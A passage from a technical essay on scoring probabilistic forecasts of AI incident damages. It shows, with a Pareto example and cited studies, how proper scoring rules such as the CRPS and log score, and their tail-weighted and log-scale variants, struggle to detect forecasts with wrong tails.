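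| $100 million | 1 in 250 | 33% | $1,130 | 0.0023 |
| $1 billion | 1 in 4,000 | 21% | $45 | 0.00015 |
| $10 billion | 1 in 63,000 | 13% | $1.80 | 0.000009 |

Raising the cap tenfold reduces the missing damage by 37% and the CRPS penalty by 96%.

### Too much tail or too little

When two forecasters are both wrong, the choice of scoring rule can determine which one scores better. Buchweitz and colleagues proved that the CRPS penalizes a forecaster who multiplies every amount by a factor above 1 more heavily than one who divides by the same factor. Their proof relies on two properties of the CRPS penalty. It stays the same when truth and forecast are swapped, and it doubles when all the amounts in both double. So the penalty for doubling every amount is always exactly twice the penalty for halving every amount. In the Pareto example, the penalties are $0.60 million and $0.30 million.

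Buchweitz and colleagues found the opposite asymmetry for the log score when the mistake is in a Pareto tail index. If the true index is 1.2, a forecaster loses 0.31 per incident by reporting 2.4 and 0.19 by reporting 0.6, so the log score penalizes the tail that is too thin more. Under the CRPS, the losses from the same two reports are $0.21 million and $3.2 million. Someone who uses the CRPS to choose between flawed damage forecasts will therefore tend to choose one that understates the tail.

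The CRPS can also give very different forecasts the same score. In *Extreme events evaluation using CRPS distributions*, Taillardat, Fougères and colleagues (2019) derived a formula for the expected CRPS when both the forecast and the truth are Pareto distributions that start at zero. If the true tail index is 2.5, their formula gives the same expected CRPS to a forecaster who is certain that every loss will be zero and to one who makes the distribution wider and reports an index of 1.17. When they varied the forecast's spread and tail index together, they found a wide region where forecasts that overstate losses can score the same as forecasts that understate them.

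The same thing happens in the Pareto example. A report of index 2 implies an expected damage of $2 million, and a report of about 0.905 implies an infinite one. Each report worsens the forecaster's expected score by $0.14 million per incident.

### Every proper score has this weakness

Two distributions have equivalent tails if the ratio of their exceedance probabilities approaches a positive, finite number as the amounts grow. Taillardat and colleagues also proved that for any true distribution with a finite mean and an unlimited tail, and any tolerance, however small, there is a distribution whose tail is not equivalent to the true one but whose expected CRPS is within that tolerance of the best possible.

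Their construction resembles the forecaster with index 3. It keeps the true distribution up to an amount u and substitutes a lighter tail beyond it. The expected CRPS then rises by at most

2 × (chance of exceeding u)² × (average excess over u)

In the Pareto example, losses above $1 billion exceed that threshold by $5 billion on average, so the limit on the penalty is about $630 per incident. The actual penalty for forecasting a tail index of 3 is $18. The limit shrinks to zero as the threshold u grows. Giving large amounts extra weight in the CRPS does not prevent this, because the forecast can still be wrong at even larger amounts.

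*Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties* (Brehmer and Strokorb, 2019) extended the result to every proper scoring rule with finite expected scores. The proof is short. Let S(P, Q) be the expected score of forecast P when outcomes come from Q. Let G be the true distribution and H any other distribution, perhaps with a much heavier tail. Let M be a mixture that draws from H with probability λ and from G otherwise.

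If M were the truth, reporting M would score at least as well as reporting G, because the rule is proper. Outcomes from M are outcomes from G with probability 1 − λ and outcomes from H with probability λ, so

(1 − λ) S(M, G) + λ S(M, H) ≤ (1 − λ) S(G, G) + λ S(G, H)

Propriety also means that S(M, H) can't be lower than S(H, H). Putting S(H, H) in its place and rearranging gives

S(M, G) − S(G, G) ≤ λ/(1 − λ) × [ S(G, H) − S(H, H) ]

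The left side is what a forecaster loses by reporting the mixture when G is true. The bracket is what they would lose by reporting G if H were true, and it does not depend on λ. The loss shrinks to zero as λ does, but for any λ above zero the mixture has the heavier tail of H.

For example, let G be the Pareto example, let H have a tail index of 0.7 and let λ be 1%. Compared with G, the mixture doubles the chance of a loss above $10 billion and makes a loss above $1 trillion 11 times as likely. Its tail index is also 0.7, so its expected damage is infinite. The bracket for the log score is 0.175, so the penalty is at most 0.0018 per incident, and the actual penalty is about 0.00004. The theorem does not directly cover the CRPS here because H has an infinite mean, but we can calculate the penalty from the gap between the mixture's curve and G's, which is 1% of the gap between H's curve and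 G's. The CRPS penalty depends on the square of the gap, so it is $99, one ten-thousandth of the $0.99 million penalty for reporting H itself.

### Why nobody can be scored on the tail index alone

If a platform asked each forecaster for the tail index instead of the full distribution, no score could reliably reward honest answers. Such a score would have to make the true index the unique best report on average. Statisticians call a feature of a distribution elicitable if a score like this exists for it. Brehmer and Strokorb proved that the tail index, unlike the mean and the median, is not elicitable.

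Suppose that such a score existed, and use the same G and H, with indices 1.2 and 0.7. Reporting 1.2 gets a better average score than reporting 0.7 when outcomes come from G, and a worse one when they come from H. For a mixture, the difference between the two average scores changes linearly as λ goes from 0 (all G) to 1 (all H). So reporting 1.2 still does better when λ is above 0 but small enough. But the true index of every such mixture is 0.7, so the false report gets the better average score, which contradicts the assumption.

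The same argument applies to the largest possible loss. If that loss is $10 trillion under H and $1 trillion under G, it is $10 trillion under any mixture of the two. So no score can reward forecasters for honestly reporting the most that an AI incident could cost.

Some features that aren't elicitable alone can be calculated from several that are. For example, a forecaster can report the mean and the average squared outcome, which together give the variance. Brehmer and Strokorb showed that the tail index can't be calculated from any finite list of elicitable features that change smoothly as one distribution is mixed into another.

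### Several scores at once

The theorem shows that each score has a misleading forecast it fails to detect, but that forecast might still do badly under another score. In *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) examined whether judging each forecaster by their worst result across a collection of proper scores could detect every wrong tail.

Suppose a collection could do this when G is the truth. Every forecast with a heavier tail than G, including the mixture of G and H for every λ, would then lose at least some fixed amount ε under at least one of the scores. By the inequality above, some score must have a bracket of at least ε × (1 − λ)/λ. This grows without limit as λ shrinks, so the worst penalty for reporting G when H is true is infinite.

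This holds for every H with a heavier tail than G, so a forecaster whose tail is slightly too light would get the same infinite penalty as one whose tail is far too light. Allen and colleagues call the outcome "all or nothing" and see no benefit in using scores this way, because the main use of proper scores is to rank imperfect forecasts. A short list of ordinary scores can't even produce an infinite penalty, because each has a finite bracket and so the largest of them is finite too.

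### What scores can still do

The theorems prove that every distribution has close neighbours with different tails, not that every distribution with a different tail is a close neighbour. Waghmare and Ziegel's statement that proper scoring rules "cannot assess tail properties of distributions" is therefore too broad as a summary of them. Under a strictly proper rule, the average score gap between two fixed forecasts stays the same however many incidents there are. In the Pareto example, reporting an index of 2 raises the expected CRPS by about 3%.

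The proofs also assume that forecasters can report mixtures. If everyone must report a Pareto distribution with a known minimum, the mixture in the proof isn't allowed, because a mixture of two Pareto distributions is not a Pareto distribution. Reports with clearly different indices then have clearly different expected scores. Bladt and Øhlenschlæger use this fact to compare tail indices. They take only the largest observations, divide each by a high threshold that rises with the sample size, and use the results to score pure Pareto distributions. They add that a fixed threshold would not be enough, because losses just above it may not follow the pattern of the extreme tail.

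The theorems also matter less when forecasts differ only at impossible amounts. If λ is one in a million in the earlier mixture, the heavier tail doesn't contribute most of the exceedance probability until losses reach about $10¹⁸, roughly 10,000 times the world's yearly output. An insurer has no reason to care which tail index applies there. Brehmer and Strokorb note that people usually want the tail index to estimate something else, such as a high quantile or the average loss in the worst cases, and that scores work better for those quantities.

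The capped forecaster matters more in practice, because they leave out losses that could happen. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a machine-learning paper that evaluates its predictions with proper scores, warns that small differences in expected scores need not mean similar tails. Here the scores differ by only $45 on a base of $4.29 million, but the two forecasts differ by a fifth of the expected damage. A long enough record would separate them, though it would have to include many losses above $1 billion. Comparisons of damage forecasts should therefore include the expected damage that each one implies as well as its average score.

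## Can scoring be concentrated on the worst outcomes?

Because ordinary scores give little weight to the largest losses, a scorer might ignore the small losses and compare forecasters only on the disasters that occur. Newspapers and courts often judge forecasters this way. After the 2008 financial crisis, the press celebrated the few economists who had predicted it. In 2012 an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter for failing to warn the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which had killed 309 people. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

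Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) collected these cases in *Forecaster's Dilemma* and showed that if only disasters count, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy" and good forecasters look bad.

### The alarmist

Suppose that a scorer in the Pareto example counts only incidents that cost more than $100 million, which are 0.4% of the total. The honest forecaster gives such losses a 0.4% chance. An alarmist gives them a 5% chance, but agrees with the honest forecaster about how damage is distributed among incidents above $100 million and among those below it. The alarmist expects an average of $33 million in damage per incident, more than five times the true figure.

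For every disaster, the alarmist gave the outcome 12.6 times as much density as the honest forecaster did, so the alarmist's log score is better by ln 12.6, or about 2.5.

The alarmist paid for this on the other 99.6% of incidents, where they gave the outcome about 4.6% less density and lost 0.047 each time. When all incidents count, the average loss is

0.996 × 0.047 − 0.004 × 2.53 = 0.037 per incident

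After 100 incidents, the honest forecaster's expected lead is 3.7, which means the record was about 40 times more probable under the honest forecast.

Lerch and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation of 10,000 outcomes, each drawn from a bell curve whose centre varied from case to case. The "perfect" forecaster knew the centre and the spread. The "unconditional" forecaster knew only the overall distribution and issued it every time. The "extremist" knew as much as the perfect forecaster but added 2.5, about three standard deviations, to the centre. The table gives the average scores.

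| Forecaster | CRPS, all outcomes | CRPS, largest 5% | Log score, all outcomes | Log score, largest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.46 | 0.96 | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 0.57 | 1.48 | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 2.05 | 0.79 | 5.90 | 1.88 |

Whether the extremist beats the perfect forecaster on the largest 5% of outcomes depends on how predictable the outcomes are. When the centre was almost enough to predict the outcome, the perfect forecaster won there too, because they had predicted the extremes. The extremist won once chance played a big enough part. AI damages are probably closer to the unpredictable end, since few people could have said in advance which incidents would be expensive.

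The same thing happens with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of quarterly US economic growth and inflation from 1985 to mid-2011. A model with time-varying volatility had the best CRPS and log score for both quantities. But on the roughly 10% of quarters with growth below 0.1%, it scored worse than a simpler model with constant volatility. Their log scores for forecasts of the current quarter were 2.02 and 1.63, where lower is better. On the quarters with high inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense.

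### Multiplying a score by a weight

Counting only disasters is a special case of multiplying each incident's score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. Suppose that the true density is g and a forecaster reports f. The expected weighted log score is

∫ w(y) g(y) × (−ln f(y)) dy

Suppose outcomes have density g and each log score is multiplied by a weight w that depends on the outcome. Apart from a constant factor, the expected score is then the ordinary expected log score for outcomes with density proportional to w × g, so a forecaster does best by reporting that density instead of g. Lerch and colleagues cite a proof that the same is true of every proper score. Any weight that varies with the outcome therefore makes the score improper.

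If the weight is 1 above $100 million and 0 below, the best-scoring report in the Pareto example is that every incident will cost more than $100 million. An insurer might prefer a more gradual weight, such as each incident's cost. The best-scoring density is then proportional to y × y^(−2.2), or y^(−1.2). This is a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 0.2, so the insurer would be rewarding forecasters for reporting an infinite expected damage.

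*Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, by Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), shows that the problem still affects published comparisons. They tested three AI weather models against the physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) on record-breaking heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model usually scored best when they counted only the records that occurred, but the AI models generally did better under weighted scores that also count false alarms. The AI models forecast records too rarely, so most of their error came from misses, while the physics-based model forecast records more often and its error came mainly from false alarms.

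They also warn about this repair. One of the paper's weighted scores adapts the squared error so that only the region above a threshold matters. If a forecast is 5 degrees above the threshold and the outcome is 5 degrees below, the penalty is three times as large as in the opposite case. Even a proper score has to weight false alarms relative to misses, and that weighting can determine which model scores best.

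### Proper ways to weight the tail

The repairs all keep every incident in the average and change what the score compares. The simplest one starts from the log score. For a threshold r, let P be the forecast's chance of exceeding r. The conditional likelihood score is

- −ln( f(y) / P ) if the loss y is above r
- 0 if it is not

Dividing by P turns the forecast into a distribution for losses above r only, so raising P no longer helps. But lowering it doesn't hurt either, and the alarmist, whose distribution above $100 million has the right shape, ties with the honest forecaster. The censored likelihood score closes this gap by charging for P as well:

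- −ln f(y) if the loss is above r
- −ln(1 − P) if it is not

The censored likelihood score is the ordinary log score applied to data that give the exact size of losses above a threshold r and label all others "small", so it is proper. It also equals the conditional likelihood score plus a log score for whether the loss exceeds r.

For the CRPS, the weight goes inside the integral, on the amounts, and does not depend on the outcome:

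threshold-weighted CRPS = ∫ w(x) ( F(x) − 1{y ≤ x} )² dx

This is a weighted sum of Brier scores, and it is proper as long as the weights are fixed beforehand and none is negative. If w is 1 above r and 0 below, the score depends only on the exceedance probabilities for amounts above r. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025), which compares an AI model with a physics-based one on heavy rain, calls this the most widely used of the threshold-weighted scores.

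A score can also weight quantile levels. The quantile-weighted CRPS adds up quantile losses with a weight for each level τ. *Proper scoring rules for evaluating asymmetry in density forecasting* (2020) lists (2τ − 1)² as a weight that emphasizes both tails. In *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026) consider this score less useful in general, because it emphasizes parts of the forecast rather than particular outcomes. For example, the 99% level might be $46 million for one forecaster and $10 million for another.

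The same paper gives the threshold-weighted CRPS in a second form, which is easier to compute:

E|v(X) − v(y)| − ½ E|v(X) − v(X′)|

Here v is a function whose slope at x is w(x). For a threshold of $100 million, v(x) is the larger of x and $100 million, so the scorer raises every smaller amount to $100 million, in both the forecast and the outcome, and then calculates the ordinary CRPS. Other transformations correspond to other weightings. Taking logarithms, for example, gives each amount x the weight 1/x. A weight that falls fast enough puts an upper limit on the score, which matters when payments depend on it.

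Scores of this form can use measures other than the ordinary distance between amounts. The energy score, for example, uses a power of that distance. Statisticians call the whole family kernel scores. *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) tests several ways of weighting them. Threshold-weighted versions distinguished better between two forecasts as the threshold rose. Versions that assess only the conditional distribution above the threshold improved slightly, then lost almost all their power because too few observations were left. Adding a Brier score for whether the amount exceeds the threshold restored that power.

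The next table applies these scores to the Pareto example with a threshold of $100 million. Each entry is an average difference from the honest forecaster's score, and positive numbers are worse. The first row averages over disasters only, and the other rows average over all incidents.

| Score | Alarmist | Index 2 throughout | Capped at $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log score, disasters only (improper) | −2.5 | 3.8 | infinite |
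| Log score | 0.037 | 0.156 | infinite |
| Conditional likelihood | 0 | 0.0006 | infinite |
| Censored likelihood | 0.037 | 0.011 | infinite |
| CRPS | $351,000 | $139,000 | $45 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS | $151,000 | $1,100 | $45 |

The alarmist does not beat the honest forecaster under any of the proper scores. The same was true in Lerch and colleagues' simulation, where the extremist's threshold-weighted CRPS was 0.575, against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster. In the economic data, the model with changing volatility again had the better score for current-quarter growth, 0.052 against 0.062.

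Even with the weights, the CRPS still favored forecasts that understate the tail. The threshold-weighted version penalized the alarmist about 140 times as much as the forecaster with a tail index of 2, who put the chance of a loss above $100 million at 1 in 10,000 when it was really 1 in 250.

### All the weight above $1 billion

The capped forecaster should be the easiest to detect with a weighted score, because they are wrong only about losses above $1 billion. If a scorer puts all the weight on those losses, the honest forecaster's expected threshold-weighted CRPS is $1.26 million per incident, and the capped forecaster's is $45 higher. This is a difference of about one part in 28,000, compared with one part in 95,000 for the ordinary CRPS.

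Even this small improvement is only apparent. The two forecasts are identical below $1 billion, so the weight doesn't change the difference between their scores on any incident. It only removes a part of the score that both forecasters shared. If the scorer uses the quantile-weighted CRPS and counts only levels above 99.975%, the honest forecaster's expected score falls to about $650. The capped forecaster's is still $45 worse, which is now 7% of the $650.

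Percentages like these are little help in judging whether a scorer could catch the error, which depends on whether the average difference stands out from the variation between incidents. The standard deviation of the difference is about $7,500 per incident, so the average reaches twice its standard error only after about 110,000 incidents. At 400 incidents a year, that takes about 280 years under any of the three scores.

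### What weights do to small samples

Weighting can make matters worse when disasters are rare. In a contest with 100 incidents and a threshold of $100 million, there is a 67% chance that no loss exceeds the threshold. If none does, every weighted score that penalises the forecast exceedance probability favours whoever gave the lowest one, so the forecaster with index 2 is certain to beat the honest forecaster.

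Lerch and colleagues saw this in their simulations. They used a standard test, with 100 observations each time, of whether one forecaster's average score was better than another's by more than chance would explain. The true distribution had a heavy upper tail. One forecaster used a thin-tailed bell curve, and a better one used an equal mixture of that curve and the true distribution. As the threshold rose, tests with the threshold-weighted CRPS and the censored likelihood favored the better forecaster less often and the thin-tailed one more often. When the thin-tailed curve was the true distribution, higher thresholds seemed to help. They suspect that this had the same cause, since the better forecast now happened to have the lighter tail.

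A more basic reason to be careful with weights is that they discard evidence. Neyman and Pearson proved that if one of two forecasts is the truth, no test with the same false alarm rate detects it more often than one based on the sum of the log score differences. A weighted score leaves out part of that sum. In the table above, the censored likelihood shrinks the honest forecaster's lead over the forecaster with index 2 from 0.156 per incident to 0.011, a loss of 93%. In simulations where one of the forecasts was the truth, tests with the unweighted log score had much more power than tests with weighted scores at extreme thresholds.

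The theorem does not apply when both forecasts are wrong, as both will be for AI damages. One forecaster might be excellent on losses below $10 million and very poor above that, and another the reverse. The first would probably get the better unweighted log score, because nearly all incidents are small. An insurer of large losses would want the second. A weighted score is a legitimate way to express that preference, but it does not make up for the scarcity of large losses in the data.

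### Checking how often and how much

Another approach is to check the forecasts against the outcomes without reducing the comparison to a single number. Allen and colleagues call a forecaster tail calibrated if the forecasts agree with the outcomes above very high thresholds in two respects.

The occurrence ratio divides the number of losses above the threshold by the number the forecaster expected. The expected number is the sum, over all incidents, of the forecaster's probability that the loss would exceed the threshold. A ratio above 1 means the forecaster expected too few such losses.

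The severity check concerns how far losses exceed the threshold. For each loss above it, the scorer calculates the share of such losses that the forecaster expected to be smaller. If the forecasts are right, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1. For example, one tenth of these losses should fall in the range the forecaster considered the top tenth.

| Forecast in the Pareto example | Threshold | Occurrence ratio | Losses in the forecaster's own top tenth |
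|---|---|---|---|
| Alarmist | $100 million | 0.08 | 10% |
| Index 2 throughout | $100 million | 40 | 25% |
| Index 3 above $1 billion | $1 billion | 1 | 40% |
| Index 3 above $1 billion | $10 billion | 63 | 40% |

These checks distinguish errors in frequency from errors in severity, which a score combines. The alarmist is wrong only about frequency. The forecaster with index 3 gives the right probability of a loss above $1 billion but underestimates how large such losses are, since 40% of them fall in the top tenth of the range forecast for them.

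That forecaster's frequency is also wrong at $10 billion. Allen and colleagues proved that if any forecaster issues the same distribution every time and the occurrence ratio approaches 1 as the threshold rises, the severity must also be right.

When forecasts change from case to case, a scorer needs both checks. In one of their examples, each outcome has its own typical size, and a misinformed forecaster guesses that size at random from the same range. This forecaster expects the right number of extreme outcomes overall. But extreme outcomes mostly occur when the true typical size is large, and the forecaster's guess is then usually too small, so nearly all of them land at the very top of the range the forecaster predicted.

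Allen and colleagues applied the checks to one-day-ahead rain forecasts at 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018, with 81,548 pairs of forecasts and outcomes. They started with 51 runs of the ECMWF's weather model and corrected its errors in two ways, one using a logistic distribution, which has a thin tail, and the other using a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, which can have a heavy one. Both corrected forecasts looked reliable in the usual checks, and the logistic version had an average CRPS about 1% better.

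Above 10 and 15 millimetres of rain, roughly the wettest 1% and 0.5% of cases, the logistic forecasts had tails that were too light. Tests rejected both their frequency and their severity, with p-values of practically zero. (A p-value is the chance of a mismatch at least this large if the forecasts were right.) The GEV forecasts did much better but did not pass every test. At thresholds of 5, 10 and 15 millimetres, their p-values were 0.00, 0.01 and 0.83 for severity and 0.59, 0.13 and 0.04 for frequency. The tests assume independent observations, but rainfall at neighbouring stations is not independent, so the evidence against both forecasts is somewhat weaker than these p-values imply.

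A scorer who looked only at the CRPS would have chosen the logistic forecasts. But the rain study had about 400 observations above its highest threshold. At 400 AI incidents a year, it would take 250 years to collect that many losses above $100 million.

A forecaster can also pass the checks without being able to tell a harmless chatbot error from the start of a billion-dollar fraud. Issuing the correct long-run distribution for every incident is enough to be tail calibrated, even if another forecaster can tell the two apart. Scorers can partly address this by grouping incidents by what was known beforehand and checking each group separately, but that leaves even fewer large losses in each group. Allen and colleagues acknowledge that their framework often cannot rank two forecasters who both fail the checks.

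### Training models to get the tail right

Many probabilistic forecasts come from models trained to minimize an average score on past data. If that score penalizes tail errors only weakly, training does little to correct them. *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues, 2025) tested two remedies on the UK Met Office's three-day-ahead forecasts of wind speed at 124 stations. One adds a multiple of the threshold-weighted CRPS to the CRPS, and the other adds a penalty for tail miscalibration, which measures how far the forecasts are from passing Allen and colleagues' two checks. The threshold was 12.5 metres per second, which wind speeds exceeded in about 2.5% of cases.

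They first trained the same neural network 100 times with the CRPS alone, changing only the random elements of training. The 100 networks had almost the same CRPS and similar overall calibration, but their tail calibration ranged from reasonable to very poor. Ordinary training had unintentionally produced some networks with good average scores and poorly calibrated tails.

The table shows how the remedies changed each type of model on later data. Positive numbers are improvements over training with the CRPS alone.

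| Model | Added to the CRPS | Tail miscalibration | Overall miscalibration | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with a fixed type of distribution | Tail penalty | +65% | −187% | −4.8% |
| | Weighted CRPS | +45% | −14% | −0.1% |
| Neural network with a fixed type of distribution | Tail penalty | +2% | −16% | −0.1% |
| | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +10% | −0.1% |
| Neural network that generates samples | Tail penalty | +57% | −42% | −1.0% |
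| | Weighted CRPS | +49% | +1% | −0.2% |

The 187% deterioration is measured from a small base, because the linear model was already well calibrated overall. In absolute terms, its tail improved by more than the rest got worse. Still, the weighted CRPS looks like the better choice, with tail improvements of 45% to 49% for all three models and much less deterioration elsewhere. Adding it to the CRPS also gives a strictly proper score, since the sum is a CRPS with a weight of 1 below the threshold and a larger constant weight above it.

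The tail penalty is not a proper score, but it is zero for the true distribution. With enough data, it therefore does not pull training away from that distribution if the model can represent it. If the model can't, the penalty makes forecasts more reliable on extreme days but less accurate on ordinary ones.

The weights that worked for wind would have little effect on scores for damage forecasts. The results in the table use a weight of 6 above the threshold. In the Pareto example with a threshold of $100 million, that weight raises the penalty for reporting an index of 2 from $139,000 to $144,000. Losses above $100 million would need a weight of about 125 to account for half of the penalty, and the average score would then change sharply with each disaster.

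### Scoring only the shape of the tail

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger score forecasts on ratios of the largest losses. They rank all n losses by size, use the one in position k + 1 as the threshold, and divide each of the k larger losses by it. If the largest losses are $50 million, $20 million, $10 million and $5 million, and k is 3, the ratios are 10, 4 and 2. They use only the tail index of each forecast, which defines a Pareto distribution for the ratios. In this example, an index of 1.2 has an average log score of 3.0 and an index of 2 has 3.7. Lower scores are better, so the forecast with the heavier tail does better. The best possible index for these ratios is 0.68, which is also the value given by the Hill estimator, the usual estimator of a tail index.

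This avoids the theorems that every proper score can miss a wrong tail, because forecasters can no longer report mixtures. The earlier Pareto forecast that mixed in 1% of a distribution with index 0.7 is scored here as a pure Pareto distribution with index 0.7. If the true index is 1.2, the expected penalty is 0.12 per ratio, compared with about 0.00004 per incident under the ordinary log score.

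The guarantee holds only in the limit, as k grows while becoming an ever smaller share of n, so that the threshold keeps rising. Getting close to that limit can take a very large amount of data. Suppose instead that the mixture is the true distribution, so that the correct index is 0.7. Below $10 billion, most losses still come from the component with index 1.2, so a scorer with a lower threshold would mainly measure that component. Only about 1 incident in 32,000 exceeds $10 billion. Collecting 100 of them would take over 3 million incidents, or 8,000 years at 400 a year.

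Even without such a complication, telling apart similar tail indices takes many losses. For indices of 1.1 and 1.2, a scorer would need about 2,000 losses above the threshold for the average difference in log score to reach twice its standard error.

Bladt and Øhlenschlæger's simulations support the same conclusion. They drew samples from two kinds of heavy-tailed distribution with a true index of 1 and used the log score to choose among 1.25, 1, 0.83 and 0.67. With 1,000 observations, the score did not clearly favor the true index as the threshold rose. With 100,000, the true index scored best in all 100 repetitions at every threshold they tried for one distribution, but only at the highest thresholds for the other, which approaches its Pareto shape more slowly. Multiplying the observations by factors between 1 and 2, to imitate incidents of different scale, barely changed the results.

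They then scored five indices on 1,340 US claims for injuries in car accidents, collected in 2002. Indices of 1.25 and 1 scored almost equally well, and better than 0.77, 2 and 3.3. The confidence intervals for the difference between the top two mostly included zero. The expected claim is finite under an index of 1.25 but infinite under an index of 1, so more than a thousand exact records were not enough to settle whether it is finite.

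Scoring the shape alone also leaves out how often large losses occur. The alarmist and the honest forecaster both have a tail index of 1.2, so they would tie. A scorer who uses this method for damages has to check the frequency separately, for example with the occurrence ratio.

The theory assumes independent losses from one unchanging distribution, and the car claims show why that matters. Among claimants without a lawyer, an index of 2 scored best, and 3.3 became competitive. Combined records of AI incidents would mix groups that differ at least as much, such as deepfake frauds and copyright settlements. The group with the heaviest tail determines the index of the whole, but it may not dominate the record until losses are larger than any seen so far.

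## In what units and what form should forecasts be asked for?

A scorer who averages scores for small and large losses has to decide how much each kind should count. With the CRPS in dollars, larger losses count more. Suppose that frauds follow the Pareto example and that chatbot errors follow the same distribution but start at $10,000 instead of $1 million. Every amount is 100 times smaller, so every CRPS is too. A forecaster who wrongly reports a tail index of 2 for the frauds scores $139,000 worse per incident on average, while the same mistake about the chatbots worsens the score by only $1,390. Skill at forecasting chatbot errors therefore hardly affects an average over both.

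### Quantities that grow by multiplication

Quantities that multiply from year to year have the same problem. One example is training compute, the number of calculations used to train an AI model. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, puts its growth for the leading language models at about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continues, compute will be 3,125 times today's level after five years. A forecaster who expects fourfold growth, which sounds close, would predict 1,024 times, too low by a factor of about three.

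Suppose a contest asks for the level of compute one, two, three, four and five years ahead and averages the absolute errors. This forecaster misjudges growth by the same factor every year, but the fifth year supplies 83% of the total error. A forecaster who expects growth of 6.25-fold a year is also off by a factor of three after five years, but has an absolute error three times as large. A contest in raw units therefore favours people who underestimate growth.

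Past growth also leaves the forecast uncertain. Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold for yearly growth, which compounds to between about 1,000-fold and 7,800-fold over five years. Growth could also slow. Training runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027. If the other sources of growth stayed the same, yearly growth would then fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold.

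Surveys of economists usually avoid the problem by asking for growth rates. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela et al., 2026) asked 69 economists, along with AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public, about US economic growth. The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year around both 2030 and 2050. On average, the economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI surpasses people at most tasks by 2030. In that scenario, the median growth forecast for 2050 was 3.5%.

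The two rates differ by one percentage point. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same study, they lead to an economy of $43.7 trillion or $54.7 trillion in 2050. If a platform averaged the CRPS of a GDP forecast in dollars with the CRPS of AI damage forecasts, an $11 trillion miss on GDP would outweigh every incident on record.

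### Scoring the logarithm

An average growth rate is, roughly, the change in the logarithm of the level divided by the number of years. Scorers can do the same for any positive quantity by taking logarithms of the forecast and the outcome before they calculate the CRPS. If F is the forecast's cumulative curve over dollar amounts, the new score is

∫ ( F(eᵘ) − 1{ln y ≤ u} )² du

Substituting x = eᵘ, so that du = dx/x, gives

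∫ (1/x) × ( F(x) − 1{y ≤ x} )² dx

Computing the CRPS on the logarithm of damages is equivalent to using the threshold-weighted CRPS with weight 1/x, so the score stays proper. Each tenfold band of damages counts equally, whether it runs from $1 million to $10 million or from $1 billion to $10 billion.

For a single-number forecast, the score is the gap between the logarithms of the forecast and the outcome. This gap is close to the percentage error when the forecast is close to the outcome. For compute, the gap after t years is t times the error in the growth rate, so overestimating and underestimating growth by the same amount give the same score.

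Taking logarithms also solves the problem of infinite scores, because the logarithm of a Pareto amount has an exponential distribution, which has a finite mean for every tail index. On the log scale, even a forecast with an index of 0.2 gets a finite score of 1.90 for a $2 million loss, compared with 0.17 for the honest forecast.

The forecast and the outcome should be converted to logarithms before the CRPS is computed. *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2023) shows that taking the logarithm of the CRPS itself gives an improper score. In its example, the logarithm of the outcome has a standard deviation of 1, but the forecaster does best by reporting a standard deviation of 0.9.

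Dividing by a baseline's score has a similar flaw. *OpenEstimate* (2025), a test of language models' estimates of real-world quantities, reports the average CRPS as a ratio to that of a statistical baseline. This ratio makes results easier to read, and Bosse and colleagues consider it largely harmless, though not strictly proper. Dividing each incident's score by the baseline's score for that incident is riskier. For large losses, any baseline's CRPS grows in proportion to the loss y, so dividing by it weights each disaster by about 1/y. In the Pareto example, the best-scoring forecast would then have a tail index of about 2.2 instead of 1.2.

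### What changed for epidemic forecasts

Bosse and colleagues rescored seven models from the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected weekly forecasts of cases and deaths in 32 countries. They applied the weighted interval score to both the raw counts and the logarithm of the count plus one.

Scores on raw counts rose with the size of the epidemic. For the hub's combined forecast of cases two weeks ahead, the fitted score was roughly 3,000 times larger when the median forecast was 100,000 cases than when it was 10. On the log scale, the two fitted scores differed by a factor of about two.

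The two scales also penalised different mistakes. In Germany, forecasts that missed the peak of May 2022 and predicted further rises contributed heavily to the raw scores. Forecasts that missed the start of an upswing in July 2021, when cases were low, added little to the raw scores but much more to the log-scale scores. The models' ranking for any single forecast target stayed mostly the same, but their average scores across many targets changed considerably. The ILM-EKF model, which tended to overshoot, did better on the log scale. The hub's baseline did worse on it because it often gave substantial probability to zero cases, which is far from any sizeable count in relative terms. The hub's combined forecast came first on both scales.

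Before scoring, Bosse and colleagues removed a few wildly wrong forecasts, fewer than 0.2% for each model, because these dominated the averages. They say an ordinary evaluation should keep such forecasts. Evaluations of damage forecasts should keep them too, since a rare, enormous miss may be the most useful entry in the record.

### What the log scale costs in the tail

For damages, the main drawback of the log scale is how little weight it gives to dollars in the tail. The capped forecaster has an expected penalty of

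∫ x^(−2.4) × (1/x) dx from 1,000 to infinity = 0.00000003

The honest forecaster's expected score is 0.42, so the cap costs one part in 16 million. In dollars, it cost one part in 95,000.

The next table gives the average penalties of four wrong forecasters. The last column shows penalties under the scaled CRPS, a score that adjusts for each forecast's uncertainty.

| Forecast | Error in expected damage | CRPS in dollars | CRPS of the logarithm | Scaled CRPS |
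|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index 2 throughout | −67% | $139,000 | 0.042 | 1.89 |
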